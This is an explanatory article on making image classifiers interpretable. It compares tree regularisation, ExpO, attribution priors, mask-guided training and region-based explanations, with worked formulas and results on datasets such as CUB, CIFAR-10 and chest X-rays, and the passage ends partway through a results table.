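# Making neural networks interpretable on raw images and other unstructured inputs

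## Why interpretability methods for tables fail on pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the species of the bird in it. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. The trained network is often accurate but almost always hard to follow, because it contains millions of weights and no statement of why a photograph got its label. Interpretability research tries to provide something a person can follow, either by changing how the network is built or trained, or by computing a post-hoc explanation, which explains an existing network without changing it.

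Many interpretability methods assume data in tables, where each column is a feature such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A person can read these values and reason about them. But a photograph reaches the network as a grid of brightness values, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels each, and none of those 150,528 numbers means much on its own.

Most vision networks have a backbone that turns the image into numerical features and a much smaller final stage that turns those features into a label. The backbone usually produces a feature map, a coarse grid with one vector of numbers per image location. The receptive field of a feature is the area of the image that can influence it, and this area can be far larger than the feature's place in the grid suggests. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*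 that features from the common ResNet backbones draw on most or all of the image, while a BagNet backbone confines each feature to a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input, or a region of inputs, contributed to one prediction. The attributions for an image form an attribution map, which looks like a heat map. A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss (the quantity that training minimises), added to encourage some property other than accuracy, such as simplicity.

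Much of the evidence in this field comes from one collection of bird photographs, CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 images of 200 species, with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a belly colour or a beak shape, and the positions of 15 body parts. Researchers who build models that predict attributes first and then species usually test them on a version with 112 of the attributes. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that the images overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which many backbones are first trained.

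### What makes a linear model readable

The standard example of a readable model is linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons why people can interpret a linear model. The inputs are tied to observations, for instance because somebody measured them. Each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's contribution. The contributions add, so a reader can consider each column separately. All three hold for a table of house prices, where a positive coefficient on the number of rooms means roughly that more rooms raise the predicted price.

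Pixels are tied to observations, since each one records how much light a sensor received at one point. But that point is a position in the frame and doesn't correspond to any fixed part of the scene. A blood pressure column holds blood pressure for every patient, whereas the pixel 80 rows down and 112 across shows part of a beak in one photograph, sky in the next and a branch in a third.

A linear model on raw pixels has one coefficient per input for each class, and anyone can read off its sign and size. For the 200 bird species in CUB, that makes about 30 million coefficients, which is already too many to inspect. The larger problem is arguably that a pixel has no fixed meaning from one image to the next. A coefficient of +0.02 on the red channel of one pixel would mean that more red there favours the cardinal, whatever the pixel shows, and a bird expert would have no basis for judging whether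 that is right.

An additive model can still be computed on pixels, but it describes images poorly because people recognise things by the relations between pixels. An edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, and a patch of brown is evidence of a wing only if the pixels around it form a wing. If we swap black and white in an image of a handwritten digit, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, every $x_i$ becomes $1 - x_i$. A person still reads the same digit, but the linear score becomes $\sum_i \theta_i + 2\theta_0 - f(x)$, so the more strongly the model favoured the correct digit before the swap, the less it favours it afterwards. A model that handles both versions has to combine pixels before it adds anything up, so we can no longer read off a separate contribution for each pixel.

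*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes semantic from non-semantic features. People can reason with semantic features, such as a person's income or the concentration of a chemical, because they "understand what changes in their values mean". Non-semantic features "lack an inherent interpretation", and images are the paper's canonical example. By this definition, a feature is semantic only if people know what an increase in its value would mean; being able to read the value is not enough. Almost every method for tables relies on that knowledge, as two well-developed regularisers show.

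### Tree regularisation

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, adopt a demanding standard of readability. A model meets it if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on single columns, meets the standard. A neural network does not. Wu and colleagues therefore train the network in such a way that a small tree can imitate it. Their training objective is

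$$\min_\theta \; \sum_n L\big(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is the ordinary prediction error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regulariser, and $\Omega(\theta)$ is the average path length. To compute $\Omega$ for a given set of weights:

1. Run the network on a reference set of inputs and round its outputs to yes or no.
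2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those answers from the same inputs.
3. Count the tests that each input goes through between the top of the tree and its final leaf, and take the average.

Wu and colleagues prefer this average to the total number of nodes because it is the number of steps a person would take on a typical case. A node count would penalise a tree that is quick to follow for nearly every patient but long for a few unusual ones.

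There is a technical obstacle. Networks train by gradient descent, which needs to know how the loss changes when each weight moves a little, and the procedure that fits a decision tree gives no such information. So Wu and colleagues train a second, small network, the surrogate $\hat\Omega$, which takes the entire weight vector of the main network as its input and predicts the path length. With $\xi$ for the surrogate's own weights, it minimises

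$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(\theta_j) - \hat\Omega(\theta_j,\xi)\big)^2 + \varepsilon\,\lVert \xi \rVert_2^2$$

over a set of weight vectors $\theta_j$ whose true path lengths are known. The examples come from the weights that the main network passes through as it trains, with random ones added because there are too few at the start. Old examples drop out of the set, since they describe a network that has moved on. The surrogate is differentiable, so its estimate can stand in for $\Omega$ in the loss.

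This works well on medical tables. One task used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, each record holding 35 vital signs and laboratory results. At path lengths of 20 to 30, tree-regularised networks scored 0.05 to 0.15 higher in AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than networks with standard penalties on weight size. Across all the tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, so they are close but imperfect summaries. A clinician was also able to judge whether the trees made medical sense, because the clinician knew what the columns were. The tree for mechanical ventilation tested oxygen and carbon dioxide levels and breathing rate, which the clinician found sensible because all of these measure breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk, which looked wrong and led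 to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

If the same kind of tree classifies a photograph, its first test might be whether the green channel of one pixel exceeds 0.41, and its second might concern a pixel in another corner. After six such tests, it outputs "sparrow". A reader could easily carry out every step without learning why this is a sparrow, and could not tell a sensible test from an absurd one as the clinician did. Wu and colleagues accept this and go further, arguing that a tree trained on pixels is "not simulable" at all. Strictly, a person with a printout of the pixel values could simulate a short one, but this would not help them understand the prediction, which is the purpose of simulating a tree.

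To get around the problem, they gave the tree the average brightness of boxes within each image, while the network still received the raw pixels. They used two collections of small grey images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing), and divided each image into a 2-by-2 grid of boxes, then 4-by-4, then 8-by-8 and so on. At short to medium path lengths, the tree-regularised networks were more accurate than networks with the standard penalties, and the boxes that the trees used often lay over the curve of a digit or the edge of a garment.

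That result depends a good deal on the images. When the image is a centred white digit on black, the brightness of a box shows whether it contains ink, and people can reason about ink in a known place. A bird in a photograph may face either way in any light, so the average brightness of the upper left quarter is hardly more informative than a pixel. Smaller boxes don't solve this, because they are closer to single pixels. Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as "only a first step" and suggest regions that follow the outlines of objects.

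Size is another obstacle, because the surrogate takes every weight of the main network as an input. The digit classifier had only about 150,000 weights. ResNet-50, a common backbone for photographs, has about 25 million. If its surrogate had 128 units in the first layer, as the digit surrogate did, that layer alone would need over three billion weights.

### ExpO-Fidelity

A network too complicated to describe with one small decision tree may still behave simply near any single input. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, relies on this. It varies an input slightly, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear function whose coefficients serve as the explanation. The quality of the explanation depends on the model, because an ordinary network may be so nonlinear near a given input that no linear function describes it.

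Plumb and colleagues train the network not to bend so much. They measure the quality of a local explanation $g$ of a model $f$ by its fidelity, the average squared gap between the two over a neighbourhood $N_x$ of the input:

$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

Lower is better. Their regulariser, ExpO-Fidelity, approximates this quantity during training. For each training input $x$, the algorithm

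1. samples $m$ points $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ around $x$;
2. computes the network's prediction $\hat y_j = f(x'_j)$ at each of them;
3. fits a linear function to the predictions by least squares, $\beta_x = \arg\min_\beta \sum_j (\hat y_j - \beta^\top x'_j)^2$;
4. returns the average squared error that remains, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j (\hat y_j - \beta_x^\top x'_j)^2$.

Training adds this number, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$, to the prediction error. Every step is differentiable, so the method needs no surrogate, and it does not restrict the kind of network.

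In a house-price example, LIME's explanation of a normally trained network gave non-zero coefficients to all 11 columns. After the network was trained with a variant of the regulariser that takes less compute, the explanation for the same house had seven non-zero coefficients, and its squared error over the neighbourhood fell from 1.15 to 0.02. A reader can use this explanation directly to estimate how much the predicted price would change if the house had more rooms, and the estimate is now close to what the network does.

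A local linear explanation predicts that moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the output by $\beta^\top(x' - x)$. For a house, $x' - x$ can be an extra room. For a photograph, the algorithm picks neighbours by adding random noise, so $x' - x$ is faint static over the whole frame. Even an explanation with perfect fidelity would only describe how the sparrow score responds to that static. Plumb and colleagues judge fidelity to be the wrong measure for images because the difference between two nearby images has no meaning.

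The cost is prohibitive as well, or close to it. With $d$ inputs and $m$ sampled points, the fit takes on the order of $d^3 + d^2 m$ operations. And $m$ cannot be small. A linear function with $d$ coefficients can pass exactly through fewer than $d$ points, in which case the remaining error is zero however wildly the network bends, and the regulariser has nothing to penalise. So $m$ must be at least $d$, and the cost is at least of order $d^3$. For the 11 columns of the housing table, that is 1,331 operations. For a standard photograph,

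$$d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528, \qquad d^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{15}.$$

This computation is for one image, and training repeats it each time it uses that image. A processor that sustained $10^{14}$ operations a second would need 34 seconds per fit, or more than four and a half days for a single pass through the photographs in CUB. These times exclude the 150,528 runs of the network that each fit requires. The matrix of $d^2$ entries also takes up some 90 gigabytes at ordinary precision.

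Faster hardware would not solve this problem. Plumb and colleagues already have a version that needs less computation, the one used in the housing example. It varies one randomly chosen input and penalises the error of a straight-line fit along it, so the computation for the fit grows with $m$, not $d$. This version could be run on photographs, but it would make the network's response to one colour channel of one pixel more nearly linear without making that response easier to understand. Their own image experiment also suggests that computation is not the only obstacle. It used MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, so $d^3$ is under 500 million and the computation is feasible. They still dropped fidelity and used another regulariser, ExpO-Stability, which only encourages the output to change little when the image changes little.

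### What could take the column's place

If pixels are the wrong unit for explaining a prediction, images need another unit that serves the purpose columns serve in tables. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observe that people looking at a digit rely on strokes, and that doctors looking at a possible tumour consider how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is. The units they suggest include groups of pixels, filters designed by experts, similarity to stored examples, and features that a network learns under constraints. Their own self-explaining networks use learned features.

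Researchers have since pursued several competing approaches. Some keep the pixel as the unit of explanation and train the network to produce cleaner attribution maps. Others use small regions as the unit and limit how much of the image a decision can use. Sparse, additive and tree-shaped models can also run on the backbone's learned features, if someone can work out what those features are. Concept bottleneck models base their decisions on properties that people have already named, such as "striped chest", while prototype models compare parts of a new image with patches from training photographs. Researchers can also leave a trained network unchanged and search its internal activity for features that people recognise. Named concepts have an intended meaning before training starts, whereas someone has to inspect learned features and prototypes to decide what they stand for.

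## Keeping pixels and training for better attributions

The least drastic response to this problem keeps the pixel as the unit of explanation. People often know how a whole attribution map should look, even though they can't say what the coefficient on one pixel should be. In a photograph of a sparrow, most of the attribution should fall on the bird. Two neighbouring pixels on its wing should receive similar attributions, because the species never depends on just one of them. A date stamp in the corner should receive none. If the attributions are differentiable, a training procedure can use these expectations as a regulariser.

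Training a network to avoid speckled attribution maps has an advantage over smoothing the maps afterwards, because it changes the network itself. A post-hoc method can blur a speckled map until it looks sensible, but the network stays the same. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, also argue that expectations such as smoothness across neighbouring pixels are hard to express as penalties on weights. Nobody knows which of a network's millions of weights to shrink so that it treats neighbouring pixels alike.

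### How to compute an attribution map

The simplest attribution for a pixel is a gradient. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for a class, $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the score rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. A saliency map shows the size of this gradient at every pixel. One backward pass, which training already uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for all the pixels.

Gradients miss an input's contribution where the network's response has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose the score for an input $x$ is $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the function is flat there. Neural networks contain many such flat regions.

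Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a reference image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in the score. In general, the integrated gradients of all the pixels sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

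The choice of reference causes trouble, though. A common choice is an all-black image, and then $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the feathers of a crow get no attribution however much the network relies on them. Erion and colleagues therefore average over many references, which they draw at random from the training set $D$. They call the result expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

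Writing the attribution as an average also makes it cheap enough for training. Integrated gradients usually take between 20 and 300 gradient computations per image, and a regulariser would have to repeat them at every step. Erion and colleagues draw a single reference and a single $\alpha$ for each image at each step. One draw gives a poor map. But ordinary training already tolerates this kind of error, since it estimates the loss from a small batch of examples and relies on thousands of small steps to average out the noise. The noise in the attributions averages out in much the same way, at the cost of one additional gradient computation per step. (For a finished network there are no further steps to do the averaging, and the maps settle only after 100 to 200 draws.)

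The argument holds only approximately for a penalty on roughness, because a noisy map is rougher than the average of many noisy maps, so single draws overestimate the penalty. This error seems to matter little in practice. In a test on synthetic data, Erion and colleagues used the regulariser to remove a network's dependence on one of two correlated features, and using more draws increased the total computation needed to do so.

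Grad-CAM, another common method, works on the backbone's feature map. For each channel $A^k$, it averages the gradient of the class score over all locations to get a weight $w_k$. It then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k w_k A^k\big)$ at each location, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image. The attributions are not strictly per pixel, since each value belongs to a grid cell whose receptive field may cover most of the image.

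### Right for the right reasons

If a person can mark the pixels that should not matter, training can penalise the gradients there. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a mask $A$ in which $A_{nd} = 1$ means that pixel $d$ is irrelevant in image $n$. With $y_{nk}$ for the correct label and $\hat y_{nk}$ for the network's probability of class $k$, they minimise

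$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards right answers, the second penalises sensitivity to the marked pixels, and the third is a standard penalty on weight size. The researchers considered enlarging the gradients on relevant pixels instead, but decided against it because those gradients can properly be small when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They penalised sensitivity to the marked pixels rather than deleting them because people draw masks imprecisely.

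Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, puts a small grey square in a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent on the training images and 55 per cent on the test images, whereas the same kind of network reached 96 per cent on test digits without squares. Training with the penalty prevented this drop in accuracy.

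Masks may take little work to make. When either of two rules could classify a set of tiny artificial images, an ordinary network consistently learned the same rule. Masks on only 50 images, 0.2 per cent of the dataset, made it learn the other, as long as every training batch included some of those images. Where no expert can supply a mask, Ross and colleagues train one network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train a second network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. An expert can then choose between networks that are accurate for different reasons.

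Saturation also weakens gradient penalties. With $f(x) = \min(x,1)$ and an input of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, although the input still accounts for the whole score. A network could therefore avoid the penalty while depending on a corner square. Erion and colleagues similarly argue that gradient penalties change the decision boundary locally but often leave the underlying decision-making unchanged. *Right for Better Reasons*, by Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, instead constrains the model's influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples affect it.

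### ExpO-Stability

Plumb and colleagues, having dropped ExpO-Fidelity for images, ask for something that needs no mask. ExpO-Stability samples $m$ slightly altered copies of an image and penalises the average squared change in the output:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \big(f(x'_j) - f(x)\big)^2$$

This formula does not include attributions. The hope is that making a network's outputs steadier will also make its attributions steadier. Plumb and colleagues check this with a separate stability metric, the average squared distance between an image's saliency map and those of its near copies. On MNIST, with copies whose pixel values differed by at most 0.05, the regulariser reduced the metric from 6.94 to 0.0008. Accuracy was 99 per cent with and without it. The saliency maps also looked much better, and highlighted the presence or absence of particular pen strokes.

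Some of the nearly 9,000-fold fall in the metric may only be a change of scale. For faint noise, the change in the output is roughly the gradient multiplied by the noise, so the regulariser mostly makes gradients smaller. If a network's class scores all shrank by a factor of 93, every gradient would shrink by the same factor and the metric would fall by about as much as it did, but the pattern of the map and the predicted labels would stay the same. The published maps do differ in pattern from the ordinary network's, so scale can't be the whole explanation, but the metric alone can't be used to distinguish a change of scale from a change of pattern.

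### Attribution priors

Erion and colleagues generalise the idea. Any differentiable function of the attributions can serve as a regulariser, which they call an attribution prior, and it need not specify a target value for any feature. For images they use total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions $\phi$:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

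A network could make this arbitrarily small by scaling all its attributions towards zero, so each map is first divided by its standard deviation. The stability metric does not guard against such scaling.

For tables they want a few columns to carry most of the attribution, and they measure this with the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income inequality. With $\bar\phi_i$ for the average size of column $i$'s attribution over the dataset, and $p$ columns,

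$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{2p\sum_i \bar\phi_i}$$

and the regulariser is $-2G$, so training pushes $G$ up. Both formulas add up differences between attributions, but one penalises the differences and the other encourages them. Two maps with the same total show how far they disagree:

$$\text{spread} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{peaked} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&6&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

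In the spread map, neighbours differ only where the second row meets the third, so the total variation is 3. In the peaked map, the centre differs by 6 from each of its four neighbours, which gives 24. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 6.4 and 12.7, so the order is the same. The Gini coefficients are $36/108 \approx 0.33$ for the spread map and $96/108 \approx 0.89$ for the peaked one. Total variation therefore favours the spread map, and the Gini prior favours the peaked one.

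Which is right depends on what the nine numbers describe. If they are pixels, a bird covers many neighbouring ones, and a network that relied only on the centre pixel would be fragile and rather suspect. If they are nine columns in a patient's record, the peaked map means the prediction depends on one measurement, which a doctor can check. Total variation makes no sense for such a table, because the order of the columns is arbitrary. For example, moving the three zeros in the spread map to the diagonal raises its total variation from 3 to 8 but leaves its Gini coefficient at 0.33. The Gini prior would be just as unsuitable for photographs, because it averages over the dataset and would therefore encourage the network to rely on the same few positions in every frame, wherever the bird was.

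The Gini prior worked very well on tabular data. Erion and colleagues predicted ten-year survival from health survey records, training on only 100 patients and repeating the experiment 200 times. Networks trained with the prior were more accurate than those trained with standard sparsity penalties, and they relied on fewer columns.

### What smoothness buys

The image results are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories, the total variation penalty made the maps smoother and often brought out the shape of the object. When Erion and colleagues added heavy random noise to the test images, the regularised network was also more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not achieve this. But the regularised network's accuracy on clean images was lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.93.

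That loss reflects their choice of the strength that gave the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10 per cent of the ordinary network's. At a tenth of that strength, accuracy was 0.925, and the gain in robustness was modest. On MNIST, accuracy fell less, from 0.9925 to 0.9836. They also took a network already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with the prior. Its accuracy fell from 0.709 to 0.699 after one pass through the data, and to 0.674 after a further quarter of a pass at double strength.

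Training a network to produce smoother maps changes how it behaves, which blurring the maps afterwards cannot do. On ImageNet the maps became clearer under expected gradients, integrated gradients and plain gradients alike, and Erion and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the network itself had changed. But the change is mainly in its sensitivity to fine detail, which does not necessarily make the network easier to understand. A smooth patch over a sparrow's wing shows that the wing mattered, but not whether the network responded to its colour, its barring or its outline against the sky. A bird expert would reach quite different verdicts depending on which it was.

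A smooth map can also highlight the background instead of the bird. If a network recognised gulls by the sea behind them, its map could be smooth and lie entirely on the water. Robustness to noise is useful, and a clean map is a better guide to location than a speckled one, but calling the result an interpretable model seems an overstatement. Both papers also rely on visual inspection to evaluate their image maps, which is weak evidence that anyone could use the maps to predict or correct the network.

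### Guiding networks with masks and boxes

Recent work mostly returns to specifying where the attribution should fall, now with outlines of objects or boxes that experts have drawn. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) recounts that researchers in the intervening years had already made attention maps a direct target of training, in one case with outlines for only a small part of the data.

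Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, compute a Grad-CAM map $H$ for each training image and compare it with a mask $M$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. They take the average of the map inside the mask and outside it,

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}$$

and add $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$ to the loss. So, unlike Ross and colleagues, they also encourage attribution on the relevant region. They need only one extra backward pass for a whole batch, because they add up the class scores of all its images before taking the gradient.

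They tested six networks on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers, comparing guidance from the masks with guidance from approximate regions produced by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They scored each map by dividing the area it shares with the object by the total area the two cover. On the pet photographs, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) scored 80.2 per cent with the masks and 3.2 per cent with the CLIP regions, but its accuracy was nearly the same, at 85.5 and 85.9 per cent. The masks gave higher accuracy than CLIP in 9 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, and higher accuracy than no guidance in 16, sometimes by a wide margin. But if a network is about as accurate when its map nearly misses the object as when its map outlines it, the location of the attribution can hardly be what drives the improvement.

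Medical images are a natural use for such methods, since a scan may contain markers or other traces of the hospital it came from. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained networks to detect 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays, using 15,000 images with radiologists' boxes. One X-ray can show several abnormalities in different places, so they compute a separate Grad-CAM map for each and compare it only with the boxes for that abnormality. They keep the strongest part of the map, $G$, where the value is at least half the maximum, and penalise the share of it that falls outside the boxes:

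$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}}$$

The penalty doesn't require the map to fill the box, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue.

| Network | Share of attribution inside the boxes | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
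| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

Each row compares the network with no guidance and with guidance at full strength. Mean average precision measures how well the network ranks X-rays with an abnormality above those without it, and three of the four networks improved. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Faruqui and Dubey also warn that a better match between the maps and the boxes does not directly show that the network relies on the boxed tissue, because Grad-CAM was both the training target and the measure of success. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) also reports that saliency was concentrated in the regions experts had marked, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training.

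Other methods don't need human masks. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), a second network learns to pick out compact regions that preserve the information relevant to the prediction, and the classifier is trained to make its attributions match them. These regions could presumably include shortcuts, since shortcuts help the prediction. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead uses the expectation that an attribution map should shift or rotate along with its photograph.

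In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran the most direct test of whether guidance changes what a network relies on. They pasted grey images of clothing onto small colour photographs and added a shortcut to the training set: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with each garment, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in up to 95 per cent of the training images but was random in the test images. Because they had built the images, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment.

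Two of their penalties act on the saliency map. One discourages attribution outside the garment, and the other pushes the map to match the garment's outline. These penalties raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. A third method also trains the network on copies of the images with everything except the garment blanked out, and its loss doesn't use the saliency map. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues report each method at the strength that gave the best accuracy on this test.

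The maps improved clearly under saliency and closely related methods, but less under methods that hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. This is a further hint that the penalties altered the explanation more than the network. Ross and colleagues had more success against a similar corner square, perhaps partly because they penalised the absolute size of the gradients on marked pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues instead penalised the share of attribution outside the garment, which a network can reduce by becoming more sensitive to the garment while still using the square. Blanking out the background prevents this because it removes the square from the images. Blanking worked much less well against the tint, which also colours the garment.

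## Limiting how much of the image a decision can use

Blanking out part of an image guarantees that a network can't use that part, which no penalty on an attribution map can do. This suggests a way to make image models sparse, as some models for tables are. A sparse model for a table uses only a few columns, so a reader has only a few things to check. A model for photographs could likewise use only a few regions, chosen separately for each photograph because the same object can appear in different places. The explanation of a prediction would then be the smallest part of the image that is enough to produce it.

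If "smallest" means fewest pixels, the task is to minimise $\lVert m \rVert$ subject to $p(y \mid m \odot x) = p(y \mid x)$, where the mask $m$ is 1 on visible pixels and 0 elsewhere. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) show that this hardly restricts what a classifier can use. They gave a classifier an evenly spaced fifth of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, and it reached 94.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.8 per cent for a classifier with all the pixels. On ImageNet, hiding half the pixels in this way lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. The remaining pixels still show the whole scene at a lower resolution, so the mask is sparse but doesn't show which part of the scene mattered. Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude that sparsity has to apply to regions a person would recognise, so that a bird's wing, for example, is either entirely visible or entirely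 hidden.

### Superpixels in place of columns

LIME, which fits a linear function to a model's outputs near one input, can work with regions. For a photograph it uses superpixels, which are groups of adjoining pixels with similar colours. An algorithm such as SLIC divides an image into perhaps 100 of them, and their borders tend to follow the edges of objects. LIME then

1. gives each superpixel $j$ a switch $z_j$, which is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if a plain colour covers it;
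2. makes many copies of the photograph with random regions covered, and records the class score for each copy;
3. fits $g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$ to those scores, with more weight on copies closer to the original.

The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the score falls when region $j$ is covered. SHAP, a related method from game theory, starts with all regions covered and reveals them one at a time. A region's attribution is the rise in the score when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

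Suppose a photograph of a sparrow has just two regions, the head and the wing. The sparrow score is 0 with both covered, 2 with only the head visible, 1 with only the wing visible and 5 with both visible. Revealing the head adds 2 if it is revealed first and 4 if it is revealed second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 3. Revealing the wing adds 1 or 3, so SHAP assigns it 2, and the two attributions sum to 5. If LIME weights the four versions of the photograph equally, it finds the same coefficients, 3 and 2, with an intercept of −0.5. Neither explanation shows that the head and wing together raise the score by 2 more than the sum of their separate effects.

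People can picture a bird without its wing, so each coefficient describes a change that makes sense to them. The fit also takes little computation, because the $d^3$ that made ExpO-Fidelity impractical on pixels is only a million for 100 superpixels. But superpixels, like pixels, have no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next, so each coefficient holds for only one image and the reader never gets a general rule to inspect. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a photograph with regions missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score for it is unpredictable.

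### Optimising a mask

Superpixels fix the possible regions before anyone consults the network. Mask optimisation searches for the region directly. It gives each of the $N$ pixels a mask value between 0 and 1, takes a blurred copy $\tilde x$ of the image as a background, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

$$-f_c\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \tilde x\big) + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

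The first term keeps the score $f_c$ for class $c$ high when only the selected region is sharp. The second term penalizes the region's area, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller region.

Without further constraints, this search tends to produce specks that keep the score high without outlining anything recognisable, because a 224-by-224 image gives the optimiser 50,176 mask values to adjust. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) calls these solutions adversarial. An earlier method, Smooth Mask, guards against them by blurring a coarse mask, which somewhat reduces fidelity.

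Extremal Contours allows only a smooth closed outline. Around an adjustable centre, the distance to the edge at angle $\theta$ is

$$\hat r(\theta) = r_0 + \mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}$$

up to a rescaling that keeps it positive. With $K = 5$ the whole mask takes 13 numbers: two for the centre, one for $r_0$ and two for each complex coefficient $w_k$. The optimiser compares the original image with a preserved version, blurred outside the outline, and a deleted version, blurred inside it. With $e_o$, $e_p$ and $e_d$ for the backbone's feature vectors for these three images, it minimises

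$$-\cos(e_p, e_o) + \cos(e_d, e_o) + \lambda_a \alpha + \lambda_r \sum_{k=1}^{K} k^2 |w_k|^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the image inside the outline, and the last term penalizes wiggly edges. Because this loss contains no class score, the contour shows which region preserves the backbone's features in general. It can't separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog" in a photograph of both.

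Karimzadeh and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs of single objects and 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The table gives the share of attribution that fell inside the outlines or boxes people had drawn around the objects.

| Images and network | Extremal Contours | Smooth Mask | Integrated gradients |
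|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 0.423 |
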